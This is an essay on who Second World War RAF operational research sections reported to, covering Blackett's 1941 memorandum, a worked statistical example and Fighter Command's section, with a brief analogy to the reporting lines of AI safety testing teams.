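# Who operational analysts should report to: the wartime RAF commands and AI safety teams

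## Commands, ministries and the scientists between them

Operational research is the scientific study of ongoing operations to improve future ones. It began in Britain shortly before the Second World War, when civilian scientists who had developed radar started to watch how the Royal Air Force (RAF) used it. During the war the RAF placed groups of scientists, most of them civilians, at the headquarters of its commands, the large formations into which it divided its aircraft. Each group was called an operational research section (ORS). By the end of March 1945, the commands at home and overseas had 200 scientific officers on this work, according to the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963).

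These scientists studied a military commander's operations, but most of them belonged to a ministry that developed and supplied equipment. The physicist Patrick Blackett argued in 1941 that they should work on the commander's own staff. His argument was about what is now called a reporting line, which determines who directs a team's work and who receives its findings.

### Studying operations and inventing weapons

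The term "operational research" seems to have come from A. P. Rowe, who ran the radar research station at Bawdsey in Suffolk. In 1938 he applied it to a small team working out how to combine the often conflicting reports of several radar stations into one usable track of an aircraft. According to *The Origins of OR*, by the American professional society INFORMS, the term at first covered research on fitting radar into RAF tactics, but by 1941 it included any research that helped officers develop tactics and plan combat operations, whether or not technology played much part. Much of this work consisted of collecting figures and doing basic statistics. The elaborate mathematics now associated with the field mostly came after the war.

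Robert Watson-Watt, who led the early British work on radar, later set out a stricter definition of operational research, which the Air Ministry's history quotes. The investigation must apply scientific method to actual operations, whether current, recent or about to happen. The people responsible for starting or conducting those operations must have asked for it. Its purpose must be to make similar operations more effective and more economical in future. The condition about who asks makes the analyst's relation to the commander part of the definition. A laboratory scientist who analysed bombing raids to promote a new device would not have been doing operational research on Watson-Watt's terms.

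Scientists had worked on weapons long before this, but some now studied how equipment performed in operations. In Bomber Command, for example, a government laboratory developed the radio and radar aids that guided bombers to their targets, while the ORS found out how well those aids worked on real raids and advised on how to use them. An inventor could show that a device worked, but it took someone at the headquarters to discover what happened when tired crews had to operate it in bad weather, and the remedy might not involve a new device.

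In December 1944 the Desert Air Force's forward airfields in Italy were badly overcrowded, often with nine squadrons of fighter-bombers sharing a single runway. Returning aircraft sometimes circled for 45 minutes before they could land, which wore out engines and cut the number of flights a squadron could make. There was no steel planking to spare for longer airfields, and no way to build new ones. The RAF asked its scientists to measure the waste and, if necessary, to work out how many squadrons an airfield could support.

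The scientists watched the airfields and went through the flying control records. On average, no more than one aircraft took off per minute, but a take-off needed only about half a minute, so the runway could have handled more. Aircraft were queuing to get on and off it because the layout dated from when aircraft and traffic were different. The section proposed separate entrances and exits, the Desert Air Force adopted them, and congestion fell.

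In a companion study, the investigators examined whether crowding caused accidents by putting pilots under pressure. They compared the accident rate per hundred landings and take-offs on quiet, moderate and busy days. The rates were much the same except on the quietest days, when they were higher and the weather was generally bad. The section concluded that heavy traffic was not straining the pilots unduly. This work required no advanced science, but it did require access to the airfields and their records, and the freedom to answer a question about the number of squadrons with a recommendation about the layout of the ground.

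### A command headquarters

The RAF organised its forces in Britain by the job they did. Bomber Command attacked Germany, Fighter Command defended the country against enemy aircraft and later escorted bombers, and Coastal Command fought for control of the sea routes under the Navy's operational control. Overseas commands each covered a region and did every kind of flying within it, as the RAF's Officers Advanced Training School taught in *The Air Ministry and RAF Commands* (1945). Each home command had a commander-in-chief, formally the Air Officer Commanding-in-Chief, and was divided into groups, then stations and squadrons.

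The Air Ministry in London stood above the commands. It administered the whole RAF and helped form strategy, but it did not control air operations from day to day. *Supreme Air Command* (Walker, 2017), a study of the RAF's high command, describes how the War Cabinet decided policy and the Chief of the Air Staff, the RAF's professional head, issued directives to the commanders on that basis. The term "Air Staff" referred both to the officers who planned and directed operations at the Air Ministry and to those who did the same at a command headquarters, and the two groups did not always want the same thing.

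The same school's *Command and Group Headquarters* (1945), a summary for student officers, describes a typical headquarters. A commander had to plan and direct operations, and also administer the force so that it could carry them out. The policy staff therefore had an Air Branch for operations and an Administrative Branch for matters such as accommodation, personnel and the formation of new units. The Senior Air Staff Officer headed the Air Branch and was the commander's main adviser on operational plans. This officer usually coordinated the rest of the staff as well, and the school called him the "right-hand man". A paper that reached the Senior Air Staff Officer was thus one step from the commander, though that step could still be difficult.

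Within the Air Branch, a plans section prepared campaigns and a training section taught new tactics. The operations section issued orders and tracked the daily state of the RAF's own forces, while the intelligence section collected and distributed information about the enemy. A scientist who wanted to know why bombers had failed to return from a raid needed material from both operations and intelligence. Headquarters also had technical specialists, including the signals branch, which handled communications. Signals mattered a great deal to the first operational researchers because radar was useless unless its reports travelled quickly and accurately from the coast to the officers controlling the fighters. The head of a technical service ran that service and also advised the commander on technical matters affecting it, so a scientist who criticised the equipment or its handling was likely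 to be criticising the department of one of the commander's advisers.

The school's description lists scientific advisers near the end, beside the financial and legal ones. At home the head of an ORS normally held the civil grade of Principal Scientific Officer, which the RAF treated as equal to a wing commander and which left the head junior to the chiefs of the Air Staff branches. According to the Air Ministry's history, section heads were partly compensated for this by also holding the title of Scientific Adviser to the commander-in-chief and having direct access, meaning they could take a finding to the top decision-maker without an intermediary's consent. They had no power to decide, however. Even senior scientists with considerable influence on operations almost always acted as advisers and left the decision to the officers.

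### User and producer

Until May 1940 the Air Ministry both ran the RAF and developed its equipment. On 17 May, a week into Winston Churchill's government and with France collapsing, a new Ministry of Aircraft Production (MAP) took over the equipment work. It was responsible for the design, development, supply, inspection and repair of aircraft and everything fitted to them, until a squadron received them.

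The creation of the Ministry of Aircraft Production (MAP) changed less than it appeared to. *The Administration of War Production* (Scott and Hughes, 1955) shows that MAP began as an existing Air Ministry department under a new name. Sixteen directorates moved across whole and carried on with their usual work. One was the Directorate of Scientific Research, so the government's aviation research scientists kept the same duties under the new ministry.

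From then on the Air Ministry and its commands were the user of RAF equipment, and MAP was the producer. The laboratories were on MAP's side. The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough worked on aircraft and their equipment. The Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), which had grown out of the Bawdsey station, developed radar and radio aids, first on the Dorset coast and from 1942 at Malvern. Such laboratories took their programme of work from MAP headquarters. According to Scott and Hughes, Farnborough had no official contact with the Air Staff, although its members could talk to Air Staff officers privately and had a good deal of influence over their own instructions. News of how equipment performed in service could reach its designers, but the formal route was indirect.

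Most of the scientists who could do operational research were on the producer's side of this line, and the sections drew on them. In 1943 MAP's Director of Scientific Research pointed out that the staff of the sections at RAF commands had all come from his ministry. He had an interest in saying so, since he wanted MAP to control the sections. But the Air Staff, which opposed this, accepted that scientists would have to come from MAP until the war ended.

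The user and the producer of aircraft could not be fully separated, because someone had to store new aircraft, fit missing equipment and deliver them to squadrons, and this work belonged partly to each ministry. From August 1940, No. 41 Group, an RAF formation that remained under air force discipline, ran the storage units under MAP's control. The Air Ministry told MAP where to send the aircraft and continued to handle routine questions about the group's RAF personnel. Scott and Hughes judge that the arrangement worked reasonably smoothly. Its main trouble was that aircraft kept arriving from the factories without all their equipment, and changing the chain of command would not have fixed that. Divided authority can therefore work, at least where both sides want the same result and can measure it by counting aircraft.

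### What "reporting to" can mean

Saying that a scientist "reported to" someone can mean any of three things. That someone may be the employer, who pays the scientist and decides on postings and promotion. It may be whoever chooses which questions the scientist takes up and which must wait. Or it may be whoever hears the results first, and so can act on them, dispute them or hold them back.

An analyst's employer, the officer who sets her questions and the first person to read her report can all be different. Suppose a physicist from the Ministry of Aircraft Production (MAP) is working at a bomber headquarters. MAP pays her and will decide whether she is fit for a senior post. The Senior Air Staff Officer asks her whether a new bombsight has made bombing more accurate. She compares photographs from raids with and without the sight and finds no improvement. By custom at the headquarters, her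 report goes first to the armament officer, who had pressed the commander to adopt the sight.

Each of these relationships now affects the analyst's work differently. Her employer produced the bombsight and may not welcome her report. The Senior Air Staff Officer asked only about accuracy, so she has not examined whether crews who use the sight fly straight for longer and lose more aircraft to anti-aircraft guns. The armament officer can forward the report, ask for two more months of data, or do nothing with it.

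If the physicist is given direct access to the commander-in-chief, the armament officer can no longer delay the finding, which is a real gain if crews are relying on the sight every night. But her promotion still depends on MAP, nobody has yet asked about losses, and the commander may not believe her. Who hears her findings, who controls her promotion and who sets her questions can each change without the others changing, and an organisation chart with a single line doesn't show which has changed.

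The actual sections had mixed arrangements of this sort. Scott and Hughes record that the Director of Scientific Research handled staffing, postings and promotion for the first section, at Fighter Command's headquarters at Stanmore. According to the Air Ministry's history, the head of each section was directly responsible to the commander-in-chief for its work. Yet the same history places the section in South-East Asia within the Air Staff branch, responsible to the Senior Air Staff Officer, and describes this as the pattern in other theatres too. Both descriptions can be true, since a section might be responsible to the commander in principle but deal with the Senior Air Staff Officer day to day.

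The question is who operational analysts should report to, in which of these senses, and how much the choice matters. If a commander acted on a finding, the reporting line may be the reason, but so may the quality of the evidence, the commander's temperament or a remedy that required few resources.

Companies that develop artificial intelligence face a version of the same problem. Such a company often both builds a model and sells its use, so producer and user are one organisation, and the people who test the model for dangerous behaviour work alongside those who want to release it. An executive whose product a bad result would delay may control the testers' salaries and assignments and see their results first. Alternatively, the company may divide these powers among its research managers, chief executive, board and outside evaluators.

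## Blackett's 1941 argument for placing analysts on the commander's staff

Blackett's *Scientists at the Operational Level* (1941) began as a talk on 16 September to senior naval staff at the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy. He explained what an operational research group was for and wrote up his notes as a memorandum. He had formed such a group at the Army's Anti-Aircraft Command in 1940, and had been scientific adviser at the RAF's Coastal Command since March 1941. According to INFORMS's *Patrick M. S. Blackett*, the memorandum helped define operational research as the RAF was starting to turn its sections into a formal system. The talk and the memorandum also won him a new post as the Admiralty's Chief Adviser on Operational Research, starting on 10 December.

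The memorandum is only a few pages long, and the Air Ministry's history reprints it as an appendix. Blackett mostly discusses where the evidence was, who could interpret it, and what went wrong when nobody did, before turning to organisation at the end. He wanted a section of analysts to be an integral part of the command, working closely with all its departments, and its head to report directly to the commander-in-chief.

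### Evidence in the operations room

Blackett began by pointing out that commanders had no scientist to ask about operations, such as which search pattern was best for finding submarines. They could consult the technical establishments, the laboratories and experimental stations of the technical branches, only about equipment. He proposed that officers supply data and an understanding of operations, and that scientists supply analysis in return.

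The data were the everyday records of an operations room, where officers directed aircraft and followed their progress. These records included signals, charts of aircraft tracks, combat reports and weather information. Laboratories generally could not get this material because it was secret. Blackett therefore concluded that anyone who wanted to analyse it scientifically would have to work in or near an operations room. He also thought scientists might need to work outside a command's headquarters, at a group, a station or a squadron.

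Specialist officers already studied operational records, so Blackett had to explain why scientists should study them too. His main reason was that many operations involved probability and errors of measurement, which scientists were trained to handle and most officers were not. He added that the ablest officers held executive posts and had no time for detailed analysis.

Blackett gave the example of an investigation into six months of air attacks on U-boats. The section would collect the records and analyse them as quantitatively as it could. It would then try to explain the results by relating them numerically to the other facts of the operations and to the known performance of the weapons. For example, trials might show that a bomb sinks a submarine if it bursts within a certain distance, and crews might report that most of their bombs burst closer than that. If few submarines sink, either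 the trials or the reports must be misleading, and the section knows what to investigate next. The section would consider a change of tactics only after this stage.

Blackett considered the first step, collecting the figures, very important because staffs were fairly often unaware of what they were achieving. Headquarters officers read each day's reports in order to issue the next day's orders, and nobody had the job of adding up half a year of them. Blackett therefore kept the section away from "hot news" unless the staff specifically asked for help with it.

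Blackett wrote that the scientist would often find that the common-sense view was correct, and the figures would then give the command more confidence in its tactics. Where officers disagreed about which of two methods was better, the figures might show that one was better in January and the other in June. In this way, scientists could help to avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion".

### From the command to the laboratory

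Blackett also traced how a command obtained new equipment. The command sent a requirement to a ministry department, which passed it to a technical establishment. The department acted partly as a filter, partly as a specialist body and partly as a post office. Only the command, with its groups and stations, knew the operational facts, so if it described its need wrongly, nobody at the department or the establishment could notice.

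A command whose bombers kept missing their targets might ask for a better bombsight, and the laboratory would build a good one, when the command's own records would have shown that most crews never came near the target and needed help with navigation. A command might also ask for something no laboratory could make, or fail to ask for something a laboratory could make easily. Blackett wanted officers and scientists to consider each requirement together at the command before sending it on. The section would explain the operational facts to the laboratories and the technical possibilities to the officers. He believed that the lack of such discussion had already wasted considerable effort, though he gave no example.

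The section would have more to do when the equipment arrived, because new devices went into service almost untested in wartime. Blackett therefore regarded their first few months of use as a continuation of their trials. The section could link the operational staff with the department that had produced a device and the unit that had tested it. It could also arrange experiments. Mathematics could help compare two patterns of anti-submarine sweep, but the comparison also needed results from actual patrols, perhaps over a long period. With the cooperation of the controllers, the officers who directed the aircraft, a section could have some patrols flown to settle a doubtful point, which an outside laboratory would have found hard to arrange.

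Blackett also wrote that direct contact between laboratories and operational units was generally essential, and he did not want the section to become the laboratories' only channel for learning about operations. If it had, information would have had to pass through one more office. This qualification also softens his point about secrecy, because laboratory staff who regularly talked to squadrons would learn a good deal about operations even if they never saw the records.

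### Two successes for A, four for B

In a small statistical problem in the memorandum, a service technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but over some period of actual operations A scores two successes and B scores four. The question is whether these results prove that B is the better weapon.

Blackett named the Poisson distribution as the tool for finding the answer, but he did not work it out. The distribution describes how widely the number of chance events varies around its average. If a weapon averages *m* hits in a given time, the chance of exactly *x* hits is *m*ˣ*e*⁻ᵐ/*x*!. The variation is larger than most people expect. A weapon that averages three hits a month will score exactly three in fewer than one month in four. In about one month in five it will score one or none, even though nothing about the weapon has changed.

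Suppose crews use A and B equally often and each success is independent of the others. If the department is right, A should produce 1.5 successes for every one from B, or 60 per cent of the total. Out of six successes, A would average 3.6. The chances that A produces none, one or two of the six are 0.4, 3.7 and 13.8 per cent respectively. A result at least this bad for A would therefore occur in about 18 per cent of such periods even if the department's figure were exactly right.

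The same sum for other assumptions shows how little six successes can settle.

| If in truth | A's expected share of successes | Chance that A scores two or fewer of six |
|---|---|---|
| A is 50 per cent better than B | 60 per cent | 18 per cent |
| A and B are equally good | 50 per cent | 34 per cent |
| B is 50 per cent better than A | 40 per cent | 54 per cent |

The results do lean towards B. A score of exactly two against four is 2.25 times as likely if B is 50 per cent better than A as it is if A is 50 per cent better than B. That would be slight evidence against a careful calculation, though it would count for more against a careless one. If the same ratio continued until A had six successes and B had twelve, the chance of A doing so badly if the department's figure were right would fall to about 2 per cent, and the commander would have good reason to doubt the figure.

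All this assumes that crews used the two weapons equally often, which can't be determined from the score alone. If they had used B twice as often as A, the department's figure would imply between two and three successes for A out of six, so a score of two would be consistent with it. If they had used A twice as often, A should have scored four or five, and the chance of two or fewer would be only about 4 per cent. Judging whether the score counts against the department's figure therefore requires knowing how many times crews used each weapon, which an analyst would find in the operational records.

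Blackett used the problem to show that judging such evidence requires a grasp of chance. He did not accuse the technical department of bias, but when evidence is this thin, it also matters whom the analyst works for. An analyst employed by A's designers could truthfully report that two successes against four did not refute the calculation. She could report the same at three against five, where the chance is still about 17 per cent, and attribute later failures to bad weather or poor handling by the crews. She could keep a bad weapon in service without being dishonest, just by asking for more data when the results disappoint her and not when they please her. An officer who had always disliked A could misuse the same six successes by treating them as proof against it.

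The commander has a better reason than either of them to want the right answer, because his attacks will fail if he keeps a poor weapon or abandons a good one. A's designers would mind wrongly abandoning A much more than wrongly keeping it. This difference matters less as results accumulate, since hardly any analyst could explain away 20 successes against 40. It matters most in the first months of a weapon's use, when there are few results and the command has to decide anyway.

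### Sitting at headquarters and answering to its chief

Blackett concluded that the scientists should work inside the command and that their head should answer to its commander-in-chief. His reasons support the first conclusion much more fully than the second.

The location and secrecy of the records, and the need to discuss requirements with the staff and arrange trials with controllers, are all reasons for having scientists at the headquarters. They don't establish who should direct those scientists. The scientists could have worked beside the operations room and still taken their instructions from a laboratory such as TRE. Blackett's points about training don't show where the scientists should work or who should direct them. Officers knew little statistics and had no time for analysis, which was a reason to employ scientists somewhere. So was his wish to send reports on operations to the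 squadrons so that aircrews could learn from them.

Secrecy was a good reason to have some scientists at each command, but it did not require every analyst to be there. *The Origins and Development of Operational Research* dates the Air Warfare Analysis Section to February 1940, under the mathematician L. B. C. Cunningham. Much of its work was theoretical, and its first two reports were Cunningham's papers on a mathematical theory of combat. Yet *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, a history of such methods during and after the war, records that the theorists got reasonably reliable data on actual combat through close association with the scientists in the field. So people away from a headquarters could study operations, provided that they had colleagues closer to the fighting.

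The case for answering to the commander-in-chief has to rest on other grounds, which Blackett mostly left implicit. One is the two-weapon problem, since a scientist who answers to the commander has no weapon of his own to defend. Another is that a study of operations rarely stays within one branch of a headquarters. An inquiry into failed attacks might begin with the bombs and end with crew training, signals or orders. If the section belonged to the armament branch, its head would need that branch's support to criticise the armament, and would have little standing to criticise anything else. A third is that staffs often did not know what they were achieving. Somebody had to tell them, and the officers who had planned the operations were not well placed to decide whether the commander should hear it.

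Harold Larnder, who had led the first section at Fighter Command, described this freedom in a 1943 paper, also reprinted in the Air Ministry's history, on the reports of Coastal Command's section. He compared a section's position to that of a court jester, who could say things to the king that would have been treason from anyone else. In a draft meant only for the command, the scientists could forcefully criticise almost anything it did.

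But Larnder set rules for using this privilege. Unless the section had orders to the contrary, a report for a senior officer was to include comments from every branch it concerned, and a scientist who had consulted those branches properly should find that they had little to add. These rules put into practice Blackett's demand for close collaboration with the command's departments. Direct access was worth having, but a scientist who surprised a branch by going straight to the commander might win that argument and then find it hard to get the branch's records for the next study. A section that did this often would soon have lost the branches' goodwill.

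Larnder's paper also shows a drawback that Blackett did not discuss. A section that answers to the user is free of the producer's interests but takes on the user's. Larnder wrote that the section's paramount duty was to serve the command. Its reports could leave the command only with permission, and normally needed a covering letter from the command's Air Staff. If the letter did not support the findings, he thought, the section must consider that it had failed, because it had not convinced its own command on an important point. A covering letter gave a report more weight with outside readers, but the rule also meant that a finding that embarrassed the command might never leave it. The Operational Research Centre at the Air Ministry distributed the sections' reports, but it had no authority over the sections and could not overrule a commander who wanted to limit a report's circulation.

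For most tactical questions this hardly mattered, since the commander was the person who could act on the answer. It mattered more when the decision belonged to someone above him. If a study suggested that a command should give up some of its bombers to another, its own commander-in-chief could not settle the question and had a strong reason to resist the finding. The US Navy's Operations Research Group reached a related conclusion in its summary report on the war (ORG, 1945). Its work ranged from practical advice to commands in the field to the statistical analysis of reports, the design of tactical experiments and help with planning and doctrine. A group at a single field command could do some of this, but to do all of it effectively, part of the organisation had to be in the field and part with the general staff. Blackett's rule fits the work that a group at a single command could do,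 but for the rest, analysts needed access to someone more senior than a commander-in-chief.

### The restatement of 1950

Blackett returned to the subject in 1950, in an article for the first issue of *Operational Research Quarterly*. According to INFORMS, he later reprinted it in his book *Studies of War* (1962), which also contains the 1941 memorandum. By 1950 businesses and civil departments had begun to adopt operational research, and readers wanted to know what was new about it, since scientists and statisticians had long studied practical problems. Blackett saw the novelty mainly in the level at which the scientists worked, their comparative freedom to seek out their own problems, and the direct connection between their work and possible executive action, and less in the material they studied.

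In 1941 Blackett argued that analysts should answer to the commander, supporting this mainly with points about records and requirements. He restated the argument in 1950, when he made the level of the work and its connection with action part of what distinguished operational research. An analyst who works beside the person able to change an operation learns which changes are possible, and does not waste months on a recommendation that nobody can carry out.

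Blackett gave much less attention in the memorandum to analysts' freedom to choose problems. He described typical investigations but said little about who should propose them. He gave this freedom more importance in his assessment of the war, observing that in most of the important cases the research groups, not the operational staffs, had found the vital problems. The Naval Submarine League, an American association, cites this observation, which the historian Stephen Budiansky had quoted. The League names convoy size as one case and thinks the same was true of work on depth charges and the allocation of bombers.

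This fits the 1941 argument well. If staffs often do not know what they are achieving, they cannot reliably know which questions to ask, and a section that waits for questions will miss whatever the staff has failed to notice. But this is hard to reconcile with Watson-Watt's definition, which requires the people responsible for an operation to have asked for the investigation. It is also hard to reconcile with the authority Blackett wanted to give the commander-in-chief, since a commander to whom the section answers can either protect or remove its freedom to look for problems.

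Some commanders wanted to restrict operational research. Air Marshal John Slessor wrote that the scientists "must stick to their lasts", meaning keep to their own trade. According to the Air Ministry, he called operational research "absolutely essential" to a modern air force in war or peace, but he objected to "strategy by slide rule", the idea that calculation could replace a commander's experience and knowledge of his men. Larnder's rules allowed for both views, since a section could write a report because the command had asked for one or because its own scientists felt they should.

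## Fighter Command: how the first section came to answer to its commander

Fighter Command already had the arrangement Blackett recommended when he spoke at the Admiralty in September 1941, but it had adopted it less than a year before. Its scientists had worked at the command's headquarters at Stanmore for two years, and for more than half of that time they had formally reported to the people who developed radar rather than to the commander-in-chief. Because the section stayed in the same place when its reporting line changed, the effect of the change is easier to see.

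### From Bawdsey to Stanmore

Scientists and officers began studying fighter control together in August 1936 at Biggin Hill, an airfield in Kent. Campbell describes these experiments in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*. She is the daughter and biographer of Sholto Douglas, who organised them from the Air Ministry. Officers on the ground practised steering fighters towards bombers, at first without radar. When the bombers flew a straight course, 26 of 28 attempts succeeded. The bombers then began to change course, height and speed, and by April 1937 the officers still brought fighters within three miles of them in 17 of 20 trials.

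The trials also produced an early dispute about who should direct research into a command's work. In December 1937 Sir Hugh Dowding, commander-in-chief of Fighter Command since July 1936, complained that he had learned only by chance of a new programme of experiments at Biggin Hill. He asked the Air Ministry to send all such instructions through his headquarters. An Air Ministry officer replied that the ministry had not bypassed him, because the station's own commander had drawn up the programme.

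E. C. Williams led the Bawdsey team whose work on radar tracks Rowe had called operational research. A station could measure an aircraft's distance to within a mile or two, but its error in direction could misplace the aircraft by as much as 20 miles. The team found it best to rely on the distances, drawing an arc around each of two stations, using the measured distance as the radius, and placing the aircraft where the arcs crossed. The team also found that RAF operators who had spent two or three hours a day at the screens for six months read them better than the scientists did.

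Another Bawdsey scientist, G. A. Roberts, went with two colleagues to the operations rooms of the fighter groups. He first studied the circuits and equipment, then gradually began to study the work of the officer who controlled the fighters.

In the summer of 1939 Williams's team went to Stanmore for the annual air exercises. The team watched the filter room, where staff combined the radar stations' reports, undergo its first major test under RAF control. Dowding found the team so useful that he asked for a permanent section. His Senior Air Staff Officer, Keith Park, pressed Bawdsey to release Roberts's team as well, and by the outbreak of war both teams were at Stanmore under Harold Larnder.

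Although the commander had asked for the scientists, Bawdsey continued to administer them. On paper, their leader, Larnder, represented the Directorate of Communications Development, which developed the RAF's radio equipment and controlled Bawdsey. His title was Liaison Officer to the Directorate.

The Air Ministry's history gives three reasons for the unusual step of posting civilians to an operational headquarters. Apart from two or three RAF officers, only the civilians at Bawdsey understood radar. Scientists were also better suited to analysing this new kind of warfare, if only because the RAF's technical officers cared more about the equipment than about the wider implications of using it. And scientists at Stanmore could send back information that would help Bawdsey develop better radar.

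None of this required the scientists to answer to Dowding, and the wish to improve Bawdsey's designs was a reason to keep them under the laboratory. The complaint about technical officers also complicates the idea that producers care about equipment and users care about results. The officers who were too interested in the equipment belonged to the RAF, which used it, while the scientists studying its use came from the laboratory that had developed it. The scientists' employer did not yet have interests that conflicted with the command's, since both badly needed radar to work.

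### The overloaded radar chain

During the first year of the war, the section spent its time on Dowding's problems. Its observers kept a continuous watch in the filter room, and it analysed almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid. Once, a radar reading put a German bomber at 5,000 feet, but the scientific observer judged from other evidence that it was at 18,000 feet, and the fighters found it there.

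The section soon moved beyond technical advice. The first filterers, who combined the stations' reports, were non-commissioned officers, and many lacked the authority to deal with the stations. Early in 1940 the section recommended giving the job to commissioned officers, and the command agreed.

Shortly before France collapsed, the War Cabinet pressed Dowding to send more fighter squadrons there. At his request, the section roughly calculated how quickly Fighter Command would stop being an effective force if it kept losing aircraft at the current rate. According to the Air Ministry's history, he presumably used the results to support his own judgement when he refused. So Dowding was already setting some of the section's questions and hearing the answers himself, though he had no formal authority over it.

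By late summer 1940, mass raids were sometimes overloading the radar system. An operator at a coastal station read an aircraft's position from the screen, and a teller telephoned it to a plotter in the filter room. A filterer combined it with reports from other stations, and another teller passed the resulting track to the operations rooms. According to Campbell, the plot appeared on a group's table 90 seconds after the first sighting, by which time a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour would have travelled five miles. If anyone in this chain fell behind, everyone after them received late or incomplete information.

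Asked to examine the problem, the section tested how much traffic the operators, tellers, plotters and others could handle, to find the weakest links. During the tests, observers recorded what happened in the filter room. F. L. Sawyer, L. G. H. Huxley and Williams then wrote a report on the whole system and its likely future load.

Their most important recommendation was to divide the work of the central filter room among the fighter groups. They also proposed a special method for reporting mass raids, and a console at each main radar station from which a trained officer could supervise the outgoing information. They wanted designers to pay more attention to operators' comfort, because small details of the equipment affected concentration.

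The case for dividing the filter room was that one room could not keep handling reports from a growing number of stations. The RAF had begun to set up separate filtering for the north of Scotland and the west of England, but stations from Aberdeen to the Isle of Wight still reported to Stanmore. Splitting this main part of the chain was difficult because half a dozen stations might see across any boundary between groups. The groups would need to cooperate closely, and engineers would have to rearrange the telephone lines. The section therefore had to show that the change was feasible as well as desirable. According to the Air Ministry, if the section had not persuaded the RAF to split the main chain, it might have remained a single unit.

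Dowding opposed the change. Campbell records that he rejected it earlier in 1940, in late September and again on 1 October. He thought it extravagant and worried about the difficulty of identifying aircraft. The Air Staff at the Air Ministry, including Douglas, favoured it because they expected it to save time. They had assumed that a group could filter reports and direct its fighters on the same table, but that table would have had to measure 50 feet by 60, far too large to plot on by hand during heavy fighting. The table's size weakened the argument about speed but not the section's argument about the volume of traffic. The Air Staff still insisted on the change after more aircraft began carrying equipment that identified them to radar as friendly.

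All this happened before the section answered to its commander. The reporting line changed only after Douglas replaced Dowding on 25 November 1940. *Air Operations by Fighter Command* (1948), Douglas's official account of his time there, starts from that date. The radar report therefore cannot be evidence of what reporting to the commander-in-chief achieves. Dowding opposed its main recommendation, which was adopted because the Air Staff above him insisted. If the section had answered to Dowding under the rules that Larnder later described, Dowding could have refused to let the report leave the command.

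Douglas also came to doubt the change once in command. In May 1941 he wrote to the Chief of the Air Staff that the central system worked quite well and that splitting it would gain little. The RAF continued with the split anyway. In his account as printed in The London Gazette (1948), Douglas stated that the split had become possible at the end of 1940, but that work on telephone lines delayed its completion until September 1941. He linked the split to the growth of the groups and to a decision to have them issue air raid warnings too. The section's advice was therefore one of several reasons for a change that two successive commanders had questioned.

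### Douglas's insistence

Douglas's most urgent problem as commander was German night bombing. On 14 November 1940, the night of the Coventry raid, Fighter Command flew 125 sorties and shot down no German aircraft. Four days later, while still at the Air Ministry, Douglas proposed giving each night-fighter wing its own engineers or scientific officers, because radar scientists blamed some of the failures on poor maintenance. He evidently wanted technical people close to the squadrons before he had any scientists of his own.

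By the end of 1940 Bawdsey's successor, TRE, belonged to MAP, and the section at Stanmore had become responsible to Watson-Watt, who was now Scientific Adviser on Telecommunications at the Air Ministry. But much of the section's work had little to do with telecommunications. It was investigating problems that only Fighter Command had, and the command's Air Staff had come to depend on it. Douglas insisted that the section answer to him for its work, and the Air Ministry kept what the Ministry's history calls "nominal control".

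In about June 1941 the section was renamed the Operational Research Section, Fighter Command, and Larnder became Scientific Adviser to the commander-in-chief. Coastal and Bomber Commands adopted the same arrangement when they formed their sections. In his memorandum that September, Blackett gave reasons for an arrangement that a commander had already demanded.

Night fighting improved in the months after Douglas took over. Campbell reports that enemy aircraft destroyed rose from two in all of January 1941 to 65 in the first week of May. Little of this can be credited to the new reporting line, because more night fighters were carrying their own radar and new ground stations could direct them close enough to use it. Watson-Watt estimated that these stations made a radar-equipped fighter about five times as effective at bringing a bomber to combat. Larnder had shown how to adapt an existing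 type of radar station to direct fighters in this way in August 1940, before the reporting line changed, and TRE and Farnborough had then developed the equipment.

The section's work on fighter attacks across the Channel is better evidence for the value of the reporting line. Early in 1942 two of its scientists joined No. 11 Group, which ran most of these operations. German radar gave early warning of the British fighters, while the British had to rely on slow and inaccurate information from the filter room. The section concluded that improving the filter room would never be enough, and proposed a separate radar station to direct the fighters. In May 1942 Douglas ordered immediate measures to improve his fighters' position, and an experimental station received the highest priority. The section found a site at Appledore in Kent and helped lay out the operations room. The station was working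 by June, and by the end of the year it was starting to control fighter formations.

A commander who wanted an answer could evidently act on it very quickly. But having scientists at No. 11 Group, where they could see the problem and work with the officers who had to solve it, probably mattered as much as their access to Douglas.

There were limits to what his support could do for the section. In December 1941 the section took a large part in trials of a new radar identification system, and was critical of it throughout. It sent the command's Chief Signals Officer a list of the weaknesses it expected, many of which appeared. The RAF introduced the system anyway, and the section helped to make it work as well as possible. Fighter Command could hardly have chosen a different system by itself, because the system had to work with the Army's gun and searchlight radars as well as the RAF's.

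### The nightly figures

The section grew into the largest at any RAF command in Britain. By 1943 it had 63 scientists, counting Larnder's post as head. They included engineers and physicists, several botanists, graduates in English and geography, and a mineralogist who became an expert on aligning fighters' guns. Small teams covered subjects such as night operations, combat films and the performance of radar crews. After new sections formed for the invasion of Europe, the number fell to 34 scientific officers, with 25 assistants.

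Much of this growth came from routine statistics. In late 1940 the section began to analyse each night's defensive flights, counting the sorties, attempted interceptions, radar contacts, sightings and combats. It broke the figures down by enemy activity and phase of the moon, and they went to the Prime Minister's committee on night air defence, among others. From 1942 until the end of 1944 the section also produced a monthly summary of night attacks on German airfields and aircraft over occupied Europe. For six months in 1943 it wrote nightly summaries of another type of operation.

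Such figures could be useful. By the spring of 1943 they had shown that fighters without radar had little chance of destroying German aircraft over German bases when few of those aircraft were flying, and that the command should give the fighter crews other work at such times. This was the kind of finding Blackett had in mind when he stressed the importance of collecting data. But once a form of analysis had proved its value, officers wanted it every night or every month. According to the Air Ministry's history, the statistical work swelled the section's staff and diluted its scientific quality, so the section tended to lose its best research characteristics.

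Answering to the commander may have made this drift harder to resist. A section that exists to serve a headquarters can't easily refuse a request for last night's figures, even if it would learn more by spending the week on a question nobody has asked. But some of the demand came from committees in London, and other commands handled it better under the same reporting line. Bomber Command gave the work to a small subsection with punched-card machines, and Coastal Command had separate statistical sections. The way Fighter Command divided the work therefore contributed at least as much to its trouble as the reporting line did.

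### The move to Garston

For a short period in 1943 the section moved from Stanmore to Garston, near Watford, a few miles away. It still answered to the commander-in-chief, but it no longer worked beside the operations and intelligence branches. According to the Air Ministry's history, the section's work "soon fell below standard" because of this separation. The section later rejoined the headquarters, which by then was called Air Defence of Great Britain.

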